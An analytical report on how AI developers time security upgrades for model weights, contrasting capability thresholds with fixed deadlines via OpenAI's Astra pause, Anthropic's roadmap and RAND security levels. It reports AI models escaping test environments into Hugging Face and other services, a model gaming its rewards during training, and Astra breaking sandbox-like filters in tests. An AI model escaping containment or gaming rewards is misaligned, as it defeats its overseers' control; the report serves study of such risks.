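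Pausing is the most expensive of these defences, because the developer gives up revenue while its rivals continue. Anthropic argued that falling behind would also leave it unable to do safety research and put less responsible companies in the lead, and in February 2026 it dropped the language that implied it would pause. The change particularly concerned Williams and Freund at first, though they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to stop. Their doubt matters for the timing condition, because a developer that counts on a pause it won't carry out will set its threshold too high. Even a developer that keeps its word can pause only its own models, while thieves may be using someone else's to get better at breaking in.

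## What did OpenAI do when Astra reached its highest cyber threshold?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, its highest threshold for hacking ability. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement.

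| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and OpenAI halts part of its research |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back |
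| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release the model as GPT-6 Astra |

### Seven months from High to Critical

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a document reporting the model's test results and safeguards, that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". About three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex reached the alarm scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. On the benchmark that tests attacks on simulated networks, it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that these scores were necessary for a High rating but didn't prove that the model had reached that level, so the company applied the label as a precaution.

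Astra's Critical rating followed 208 days later, or just under seven months. It is fairer to compare the two dates on which OpenAI could not rule out a level, 5 February and 7 August, which are six months apart. Both figures measure the time between OpenAI's decisions. The company hasn't published when either model first had the relevant ability.

If OpenAI had started building Critical security at the High threshold, it would have had six or seven months. Judging by Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade, that is enough time for network restrictions and some of the slower software work, but not for a new building or a new chip.

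There is little sign that OpenAI used the time this way. The February card covers weight protection in two short paragraphs, which mention access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. They refer to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a July 2025 product and the first that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI seems to have copied the text from that launch, so its weight security may not have changed much when a model reached High in a second area. The card describes the work to prevent misuse by customers in far more detail and says it took months.

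In the February card, OpenAI also narrowed the High trigger. It wrote that its framework could seem to require safeguards for internal use of any model with High hacking ability, but that it had meant to require them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust tests for that autonomy.

### Which pauses did the threshold cause?

OpenAI had two reasons to stop work that summer. The first was the July incident, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

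Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then checked each research job before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its 1 September post links this pause to the incident, so the pause would probably have happened even without a capability threshold.

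The second reason for the slowdown was the threshold. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that Astra might be Critical. From then on, any Astra work had to meet the strictest security requirements or stop. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs on hold because it had not yet moved them to the new environments.

The pause in the large training run for future versions of Astra is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI held the run back while it tested safeguards and gathered evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place and four days before it formally declared Astra Critical. OpenAI didn't say when the pause began.

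The delay to Astra's release also had more than one cause. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. But according to Forlini, the company said at a briefing on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's written accounts make it more likely that the incident started the security work and that reaching the threshold extended it.

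OpenAI therefore had more lead time than the 27 days between the announcement and the release. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to the dates in a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. By the announcement on 7 August, it had been working on stronger isolation for at least 17 days, and by the release for at least 44. Without the incident, OpenAI would have had to start this work when Astra's test results came in, and then either keep Astra on hold for longer or resume with weaker controls.

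### What OpenAI added and what is missing

OpenAI's 7 August announcement listed isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, additional monitoring and detection, and stronger protection and encryption of model weights. OpenAI was also adding sandboxed execution, which runs a model's code in a closed-off part of a computer. It hasn't published lead times for these measures, so the table sorts the main ones by how long they probably take, using the classes from the earlier comparison of upgrades.

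| Measure | Probable lead time | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping Astra work that misses the requirements | Immediate | Threshold |
| Cutting risky research jobs off from the internet | Days | Incident |
| Withdrawing permanent permissions and removing vulnerable shared services | Weeks | Mainly the incident |
| Isolated networks and test environments | Weeks, and longer to move every job | Both |
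| Encryption and tighter access for Astra's checkpoints | Weeks to months | Threshold |
| Keeping weights encrypted while a chip uses them | A year or more | Not announced |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | Possibly years | Not announced |
| Accelerators that shut out their host computer | Years | Not announced |
| Secure buildings, intensive vetting and supplier checks | Years | Not announced |

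OpenAI designed the network isolation so that someone who breaks into one research job, or a model that escapes from one, would have to defeat at least one more barrier to reach the internet or other internal networks. Another containment failure at OpenAI later in September showed that the isolation was still incomplete.

Checkpoint encryption targets theft more directly, because a thief who copies an encrypted checkpoint can't use it without the key. Unlike confidential computing, ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions checkpoint encryption but doesn't specify whether it protects weights in use. OpenAI's governance framework had already listed encryption of unreleased weights as a standard measure in May, and the company hasn't explained what the August version added.

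The security controls section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't name a RAND level or say which attackers the controls should stop. Much of it repeats the February card: access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and the same three security teams. It adds continuous automated testing of the sandboxes and stronger network isolation for risky research. Judging by the two cards' security sections, the step from High to Critical changed how OpenAI contains its models more than how it protects their weights from spies.

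OpenAI has known about the slower measures for some time. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls for six investments, including trusted computing for accelerators and new forms of physical security for data centres, and warns that they will require research and commitment. The Astra controls made progress on another of the six, network isolation, but the card's section on security controls mentions neither secure accelerators nor data-centre buildings.

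OpenAI may have taken some of these measures without announcing them. The card summarises an internal report that also contains details OpenAI considers useful to attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the exact limit on outgoing data, but a weaker reason not to say whether hardware enforces it. Anthropic disclosed that it had bandwidth limits without revealing the numbers.

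One of OpenAI's tests shows why the missing hardware matters. The company gave Astra 22 challenges built around software similar to what it uses internally, such as programs that read files or filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke into 10 of the targets, including one of the three traffic filters, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke into only one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI points out that its real systems have further layers behind this software, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could escape from them. But such flaws are why RAND wants hardware limits from SL4 upwards, and a thief with a model like Astra could find them too.

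### Anthropic moved its engineers before its incidents

Anthropic made a similar upgrade in 2026, but for a different reason. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. The company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The post does not attribute the effort to a formal threshold, a fixed date or a break-in.

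Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, two or three months later. By then, Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

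The weights probably needed better protection even before this early start. Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February, when it undid three days of the run because the model had learned to game its rewards. So a partly trained version existed for at least a month before the security effort began, and for several months before most teams finished. Anthropic hasn't said when the model first became worth stealing, so it is unknown how long the weights went without enough protection, if they did.

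On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, but admits that its spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks.

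According to the letter from Casar's office, the first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. A developer that upgrades security after incidents is therefore also delayed by the time it takes to detect them, and Anthropic's delay might have been longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its incident.

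Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened security for different reasons but made similar changes. Both withdrew permanent permissions, restricted outgoing traffic, isolated their computing jobs and retired shared internal services. Neither reported new chips or buildings. This suggests that they chose controls based more on what engineers could finish in a few months than on what had prompted the work.

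### Did OpenAI wait for the right controls or the quick ones?

On a favourable reading, the threshold worked. OpenAI stopped valuable research, at what it says was great cost, and kept some of it on hold until the controls were ready. Its precautionary rule meant that the strictest requirements applied 25 days earlier than if it had waited until 1 September, when it was convinced that Astra was Critical. No regulator ordered the pause, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

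The less favourable reading is that OpenAI chose controls it could build in weeks and then called them sufficient. It had published no security standard for Critical models before August. It said it "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote the requirements while its research was on hold, then decided for itself when it had met them. A company in that position has a strong incentive to leave out anything that takes three years. Forlini noted in August that it was difficult to say whether the new measures were adequate.

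Quick controls may still have been right for the dangers OpenAI had in mind. On 1 September it said Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it acted without authorisation. Isolation helps with unauthorised action. OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and restricted access against misuse. It initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI did not list theft as a separate danger, although these measures don't apply to a stolen copy.

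How much that omission matters depends on who would want to steal Astra. Without expert guidance, the model built a working attack on a hardened browser in 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had extra protections. An intelligence service would have an obvious use for such a tool. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A state with excellent hackers may gain less from Astra than a state with less skilled ones.

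Both readings are partly right. Reaching the threshold made OpenAI stop until it had better containment, which it could build quickly. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI had adequate protection against theft by a capable state when it resumed, and the slow measures would have been ready only if it had started them years earlier.

OpenAI may get another chance in biology, where it rates Astra High. According to the system card, the company has begun preparing for a Critical model. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders and has expanded its list of possible safeguards. If it publishes the security requirements before such a model exists, outsiders will be able to check whether it waits until it has met them.

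## What is the case for hardening now, on a fixed schedule?

Before OpenAI resumed work on Astra, it added controls that engineers could finish in weeks. Advocates of an early start want developers to begin the slow work too, before test results show it is needed. Most want the buildings, chips and vetting organisations to be available by a certain year, so that developers can use them when they have to, but don't want developers to operate under state-proof security today.

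### Who wants full protection now?

*Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is a well-known call to start hardening security early. Aschenbrenner thought AGI, meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, was a real possibility within three to four years.

He wanted research secrets, such as new training methods, fully protected immediately. He was more patient about model weights, since China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI had made it. But he expected that securing weights against states would take many years, so he wanted a crash programme to begin at once. A developer that started too late would have to choose between continuing with a model it couldn't protect and stopping until the security was ready, possibly losing its lead.

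In its 2024 report, RAND also urged an early start on the most advanced defences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites that advice and adds a diplomatic reason for it. If countries agree to limit how they use AI, inspectors will have to watch every running copy of a model. That is feasible only if the weights stay in a few known data centres and each side can check that nobody has smuggled out a copy.

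In his 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo, first author of RAND's report, proposed a national programme that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. The government would first build small pilot facilities to run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He wanted to give the country the option of SL5 while leaving open whether anyone would use all of it.

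| Proposal | Wanted in use right away | Wanted ready for later |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Strict protection of research secrets, and defences against ordinary espionage | State-proof security for weights |
| Nevo for IFP, 2025 | Not the main aim | Tools and tested facilities for SL5, within two to three years |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Not the main aim | The option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with activation within six months of a decision |
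| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, July 2026 | Basic protection of research secrets, which most developers could start on | Plans for buildings, vetting and supplier checks, if a developer may ever need them |

All four rely on the argument that the slowest security upgrades take longer than the warning a threshold gives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the claim that these upgrades are slow, judging that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. How much warning a threshold would give has to be forecast, as it does in another field where governments have already set dates.

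### How governments scheduled the replacement of encryption

When two computers open an encrypted connection, they first agree on a secret key, a step called key establishment. They also use digital signatures to check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the common methods for both. Nobody is known to have built one, but governments are already replacing these methods with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

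They can't safely wait for the machine, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting time pressure into an inequality, which *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC* gives as

X + Y > Q.

X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and Q is the time until attackers can break the old methods. If X + Y > Q, the organisation is already too late to protect all its data.

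Suppose a ministry has files that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 6 years to change its systems, and expects a quantum computer in 12. A file it sends in year 6, just before finishing the change, must stay secret until year 16, but a spy who recorded the transmission can read it from year 12. To avoid this, the ministry would have to finish by year 2, four years sooner than it can.

The US president ordered federal agencies to meet fixed dates in June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers their most important systems but excludes national security systems. Other governments and several companies have dates of their own:

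| Who must change, or plans to | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, for high-value and high-impact systems | Key establishment | 31 December 2030 |
| The same agencies and systems | Digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| US agencies | Full migration | 2035 |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Milestones for critical government systems | Between 2028 and 2030 |
| Critical infrastructure in the EU | Complete transition | 2030 |
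| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Full migration | 2029 |

*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports the dates for the four governments and the companies. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives the European date, and FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* gives the date for full US migration.

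These dates also rest on forecasts, and governments have had to change them. In 2022, the US government aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. NIST finished the first standards in 2024, and companies such as Microsoft warned that the machine might arrive sooner than expected. The new order then made the deadlines for the most important systems about four to five years earlier. NIST says the new deadlines "leave little margin". Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was far too late.

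### Do model weights fit the same rule?

Weights resemble encryption in that Y is long and nobody knows Q, here the time until a model first needs state-proof security. But X hardly matters. A secret file recorded today may still be damaging in ten years, while a model stolen today will probably be obsolete by then. Developers need to protect the dangerous model, which doesn't exist yet, and can mostly ignore how long today's models stay secret. The inequality then shrinks to

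Y > Q.

If state-proof security takes five years to build and the first model that needs it will arrive in three, a developer starting today will finish two years late. If that model will arrive in ten years, the developer can wait five years before starting. The case for starting early on weight security therefore depends more on forecasts than the case for replacing encryption, where data that must stay secret for a long time can justify immediate work even if a quantum computer able to break the encryption is fifteen years away.

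A threshold is also more useful for AI than it would be for encryption. A foreign government might build a quantum computer in secret, so the organisations whose messages it can read may never learn that the threshold has been crossed. An AI developer has the dangerous model on its own servers and can test it, although the delays in testing show that it may still find out late.

Agencies can buy products that follow finished post-quantum standards, and the president can order them to do so. But SL5 has only a first draft of a standard, written with companies that haven't promised to adopt it. A deadline for SL5 therefore covers research and design as well as installation, and research and design are harder to schedule.

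### Research methods are worth stealing before any model is dangerous

The comparison with recorded messages fits research methods better than it fits weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to select training data or a trick that lets a finished model answer faster.

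Such insights reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. Developers also increased the computing power used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 15 each year. A spy who steals only the methods can get the threefold efficiency gain without buying any chips.

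Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useful only to a thief who can train models, which takes chips, data and engineers. But a state with those resources can apply the method to every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much better at following instructions. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved each of their later models.

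A capability threshold can't protect such a method in time. Developers test for thresholds on finished or partly trained models, and a researcher may discover the method in a small experiment long before anyone uses it in a dangerous model. Mosca's inequality applies here with X included. Suppose a method stays useful for three years, better protection takes two years to build, and the first dangerous models are four years away. Three plus two is more than four, so the inequality holds. If the developer invents a method in the second year, spies can steal it before the protection is ready, and it will still be useful when the dangerous models arrive.

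According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give a developer an advantage for only weeks and others for years, since competitors may discover them independently or find something better. They take no position on which methods developers should keep secret, and they point out that spreading a method can benefit society. The case for secrecy is weaker for a technique that improves medical reasoning than for one that makes weapons easier to build.

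Methods are also harder to guard than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation. The 20 experts consulted for the study rated human sources and careless employees as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of RAND's scale. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know a complete method, which changes how researchers work together.

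Aschenbrenner cites a Google employee charged with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, he pasted the code into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. Google did not immediately detect him, even though Aschenbrenner thought it probably had the best security of any AI developer.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a Chinese laboratory that uses an American technique may have stolen it, read about it, hired someone who knew it or invented it independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but that is little evidence about whether methods leaked.

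The argument from research methods is a good reason to act now, at least on vetting and access, but a weak reason to set a deadline of 2028 or 2029, because by then rivals could already have the methods that developers are inventing today.

### Is a date harder to reinterpret?

A fixed deadline is harder to avoid quietly than a capability threshold. A developer can postpone a deadline of 31 December 2028, but outsiders will notice because everyone can see whether the date has passed. With a threshold, the developer judges whether its own model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, and it has to pay for stronger security if the answer is yes.

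*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how vague a conditional promise can be. One developer promised to protect its weights "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in certain dangerous areas. The controls would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The developer scored zero for quantitative security thresholds. If the promise included a target year, outsiders would know when to ask whether the weights were protected against states.

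A fixed date would prevent a company from delaying a security upgrade unnoticed, but it would not ensure that the protection was good enough. A company that writes its own standard could still weaken it. Anthropic could have narrowed its ASL-3 standard shortly before a deadline, just as it did before activation.

The post-quantum schedule is stronger because it combines dates with published algorithms, so an auditor can check whether a system uses an approved method. The US order also calls for machine-readable inventories of the cryptography in hardware and software. A promise to reach "SL5 by 2029" would need similar detail, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about what belongs at that level.

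Neither a date nor a threshold helps if a company also sets too weak a standard. In 2025, Nevo complained that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a security level that isn't meant to stop criminal gangs, for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

### What would an early start cost?

The LessWrong post *implications of the ai security gap* warns that state-proof security would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. This is a particular concern for safety researchers because, in the draft SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues, anyone who studies a model's internal workings needs direct access to the weights and so would have to work inside the most restricted part of the network.

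Aschenbrenner replies that it is better for American developers to keep 90% of their speed as an advantage than to have spies take everything. His comparison assumes that theft is certain without the new security and impossible with it. A fairer test treats both as probabilities. If security slows research by a share s, and theft would wipe out the whole advantage, the upgrade pays off when

(1 − s) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀,

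where p₀ is the chance of theft without the upgrade and p₁ the chance with it. If p₀ is 30% and the slowdown is 10%, the upgrade must bring the chance of theft below about 22%. If the slowdown is 25%, it must bring it below about 7%. Nobody has measured these numbers for SL5, so Aschenbrenner may be right, but his 10% is only an example.

He also argues that a government will eventually insist on strict security, and that imposing it all at once would disrupt research more than introducing it gradually. Nevo avoids much of this disruption by asking only for preparation. A secure building doesn't slow researchers down until they have to use it, though it takes money and engineers from other work.

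A developer that is alone in paying for security may fall behind its competitors. Nevo and Aschenbrenner both accept this, and conclude that companies won't spend enough unless someone outside requires the spending or funds it. A shared date handles this problem better than a shared threshold because it makes every developer pay at the same time. Under a threshold, the leading developer has to pay first because its models reach the threshold first.

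A date shared by American companies would not bind developers in China. Aschenbrenner answers that those developers would gain more from stealing American work than from a modest American slowdown. He also thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would not. His argument depends on America having a substantial lead that good security can preserve.

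An organisation that builds early may build the wrong thing. SIKE was one of four post-quantum encryption methods still being considered in 2022, according to Techzine. Two researchers at KU Leuven broke it in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. An agency that had installed SIKE ahead of its deadline would have had to replace it.

AI developers face the same danger with special chips and with data centres designed around today's training methods, and they can reduce it by testing small versions first. NIST must complete a post-quantum pilot on some of its own systems by the end of 2027, three years before the first big deadline, and Nevo's pilot facilities have the same purpose. NIST also allows very sensitive systems to combine old and new encryption, which uses more computing power but gives two layers of protection.

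A vetting organisation or a well-placed secure site will probably still be useful after several generations of models, while a particular accelerator may be obsolete within a few years. This is a reason to start vetting and site planning first, and to put off large chip orders for as long as their lead time allows.

Anyone can download an open model. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, someone who steals a frontier model gets its capabilities about four months before they are freely available. Spending years and billions of dollars to protect so short a lead may seem wasteful.

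The objection is fairly strong if the worry is a small terrorist group. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, the group no longer needs to steal anything, so perfect weight security would have delayed it by only four months. But the objection assumes that open models will stay four months behind, including in dangerous abilities. A developer may also keep its best model for internal use, in which case its lead is longer than a comparison of released models suggests.

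A four-month lead can matter more against a rival state. At fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, four months corresponds to a factor of about 2.5. If AI begins to automate research, developers could make much more progress in that time, and a state that steals the model could immediately use it to speed up its own research. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model, so the thief may gain more than the lead that one model provides. Better security might also lengthen the lead if rivals keep up partly by learning developers' secrets.

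### Is 2028 or 2029 soon enough?

The draft SL5 standard is meant mainly for developers approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite two forecasts of when that might happen. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own, or roughly March 2027 to March 2028 counting from the draft's publication. Both companies benefit when investors believe in fast progress, so these forecasts deserve some suspicion.

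Others have long expected slower progress. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The last row of the next table therefore covers the case where no model needs SL5 until the end of 2035.

The table assumes that the SL5 option becomes available at the end of the year, the developer decides to use it that day, and activation takes the full six months. The last column shows a developer that waits for a threshold instead. It gets 12 months of warning, but testing takes 2 months and the upgrade takes 36, so its exposure gap is always 2 + 36 − 12 = 26 months.

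| A model first needs SL5 at the end of | Option ready in 2028, active in June 2029 | Option ready in 2029, active in June 2030 | Threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 27 months exposed | 39 months exposed | 26 months exposed |
| March 2028 | 15 months exposed | 27 months exposed | 26 months exposed |
| December 2028 | 6 months exposed | 18 months exposed | 26 months exposed |
| December 2035 | 78 months early | 66 months early | 26 months exposed |

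The SL5 target comes too late by the forecasts cited in its own proposal. Even if the task force succeeds in 2028 and automated research arrives only at the end of that year, the model goes without full protection for six months. The target still does better than the threshold in most rows, but slightly worse for the earliest forecast. Under that forecast, a developer that relied on the date alone could be training the model SL5 was meant for and still have to wait more than two years for SL5.

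Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could also serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. His programme would take two to three years, so if the government had started it in 2025, it would have finished in 2027 or 2028. A shelter that can run a model but not train one would protect the finished weights, provided nobody had already stolen them from the training site.

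If SL5 is not needed until 2035, the fixed date will have been more than five years too early. A developer that put SL5 into use in 2029 would have slowed its researchers throughout that time for little benefit. One that only prepared the option would have lost much less, mainly the money spent on idle buildings and on chips it would have to replace anyway. This favours proposals to have the means for SL5 ready by a fixed date over any proposal to have the full controls in daily use by then.

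A developer can revise its date when forecasts change, as the US government did for encryption, but it can bring the date forward only as far as the remaining work allows. If it learns in 2027 that it will need SL5 within a year, and its new chips are still two years away, setting an earlier deadline won't make them arrive sooner.

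## Why did Anthropic turn to dated goals, and has it met them?

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied stronger security to higher capability thresholds. It now recommends the stricter standards to the whole industry and sets itself separate safety goals with target dates. Anthropic reports that it has broadly met the security goals that have come due, after postponing one by four and a half months. Its largest security goal, a general hardening of its systems, is due on 1 July 2027.

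### What does Anthropic still promise unconditionally?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each threshold, what the company will do by itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The parts that bear on theft are:

| When models can | Anthropic will, whatever others do | Anthropic recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
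| Significantly help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete ambitious security research, and record and analyse all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and protection even against insiders with the highest access |

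ASL-3 is therefore the only security standard that Anthropic still promises to meet unconditionally, however capable its models become. It promises to maintain equally rigorous protections but does not guarantee that they will keep working against future attackers.

For automated research, Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4, which covers only routine state operations. Yet it also wants developers to show that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thief. Anthropic's assumption of an industry-wide safety regime partly explains this gap, because members wouldn't have to treat each other as thieves. If the most capable states stayed outside that regime, SL4 would probably be too low.

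Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with modest requirements and adds stricter ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay development. The first applies if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay development until it can, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second applies if all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their protection and delay until it does. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors'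 unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, so they may rarely apply.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently, it seems, on 8 July with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). None of the revisions added a new duty to protect model weights. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. It also rewrote the threshold for automated research twice.

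Under the July wording, models cross this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if overall AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. They do not cross it if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, so a developer could depend heavily on AI to do its research and still be below the threshold.

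### How the roadmap works

Anthropic publishes its dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that models don't cause harm on their own) and public policy. In February, the company described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It reports whether it has met each one, logs every change and keeps an archive of earlier versions. If it misses a goal, it must discuss this in its next Risk Report, a document on the dangers of its models that it publishes every three to six months, but it doesn't have to stop training or delay a release.

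The goals can change, but Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to make them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It wants the roadmap to be a "forcing function", meaning a public target that makes departments with different managers and priorities work together.

### Karnofsky's case against a binding trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 according to Williams and Freund, began pushing for the change in February 2025. His argument starts from a forecast by Anthropic's leaders, who saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next high thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed programmes once they did. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the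 effect was similar.

The lead time was so much longer than the warning time that only a long pause could prevent an exposure gap. Karnofsky thought that such a pause would do little good if only Anthropic paused. Some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity to overtake. Governments probably wouldn't treat it as an alarm either, because the tests would leave doubt about whether the model was dangerous.

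The old rule also gave the people assessing models a reason to deny that a model had crossed a high threshold, or to judge the safeguards nearly good enough. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone at Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, but he says he felt this pressure himself.

He also thought the distant requirements motivated people poorly. ASL-3 had given staff a difficult but reachable target, at least for protection against jailbreaks. For the next level, they could either take on work that was unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compared them to a runner, who will get a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

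Karnofsky also doubted the emphasis on weights. He considered the limits on outgoing data fairly worthwhile, but worried that ASL-3 had distracted from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against all sorts of attacks. This helps explain why general hardening became the roadmap's main security goal.

His argument is strong against a promise to reach SL5 within two years, which also looks unrealistic given RAND's estimates. It is weaker as a defence of making so few binding promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the roadmap's safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. None of these commitments would have forced Anthropic into a long pause.

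### Did Anthropic drop the promise when it began to bind?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Habryka, who had already disputed Anthropic's compliance with ASL-3, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considers the move from conditions to milestones a meaningful breach of a promise. Other critics objected that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can remove the condition for a pause whenever it no longer wants to pause.

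Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it contained an escape clause in case other developers didn't adopt similar protections. Williams and Freund show that this clause was much narrower at first. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers had good reason to think that the 2023 promise was close to unconditional, but less reason to think so after the second version.

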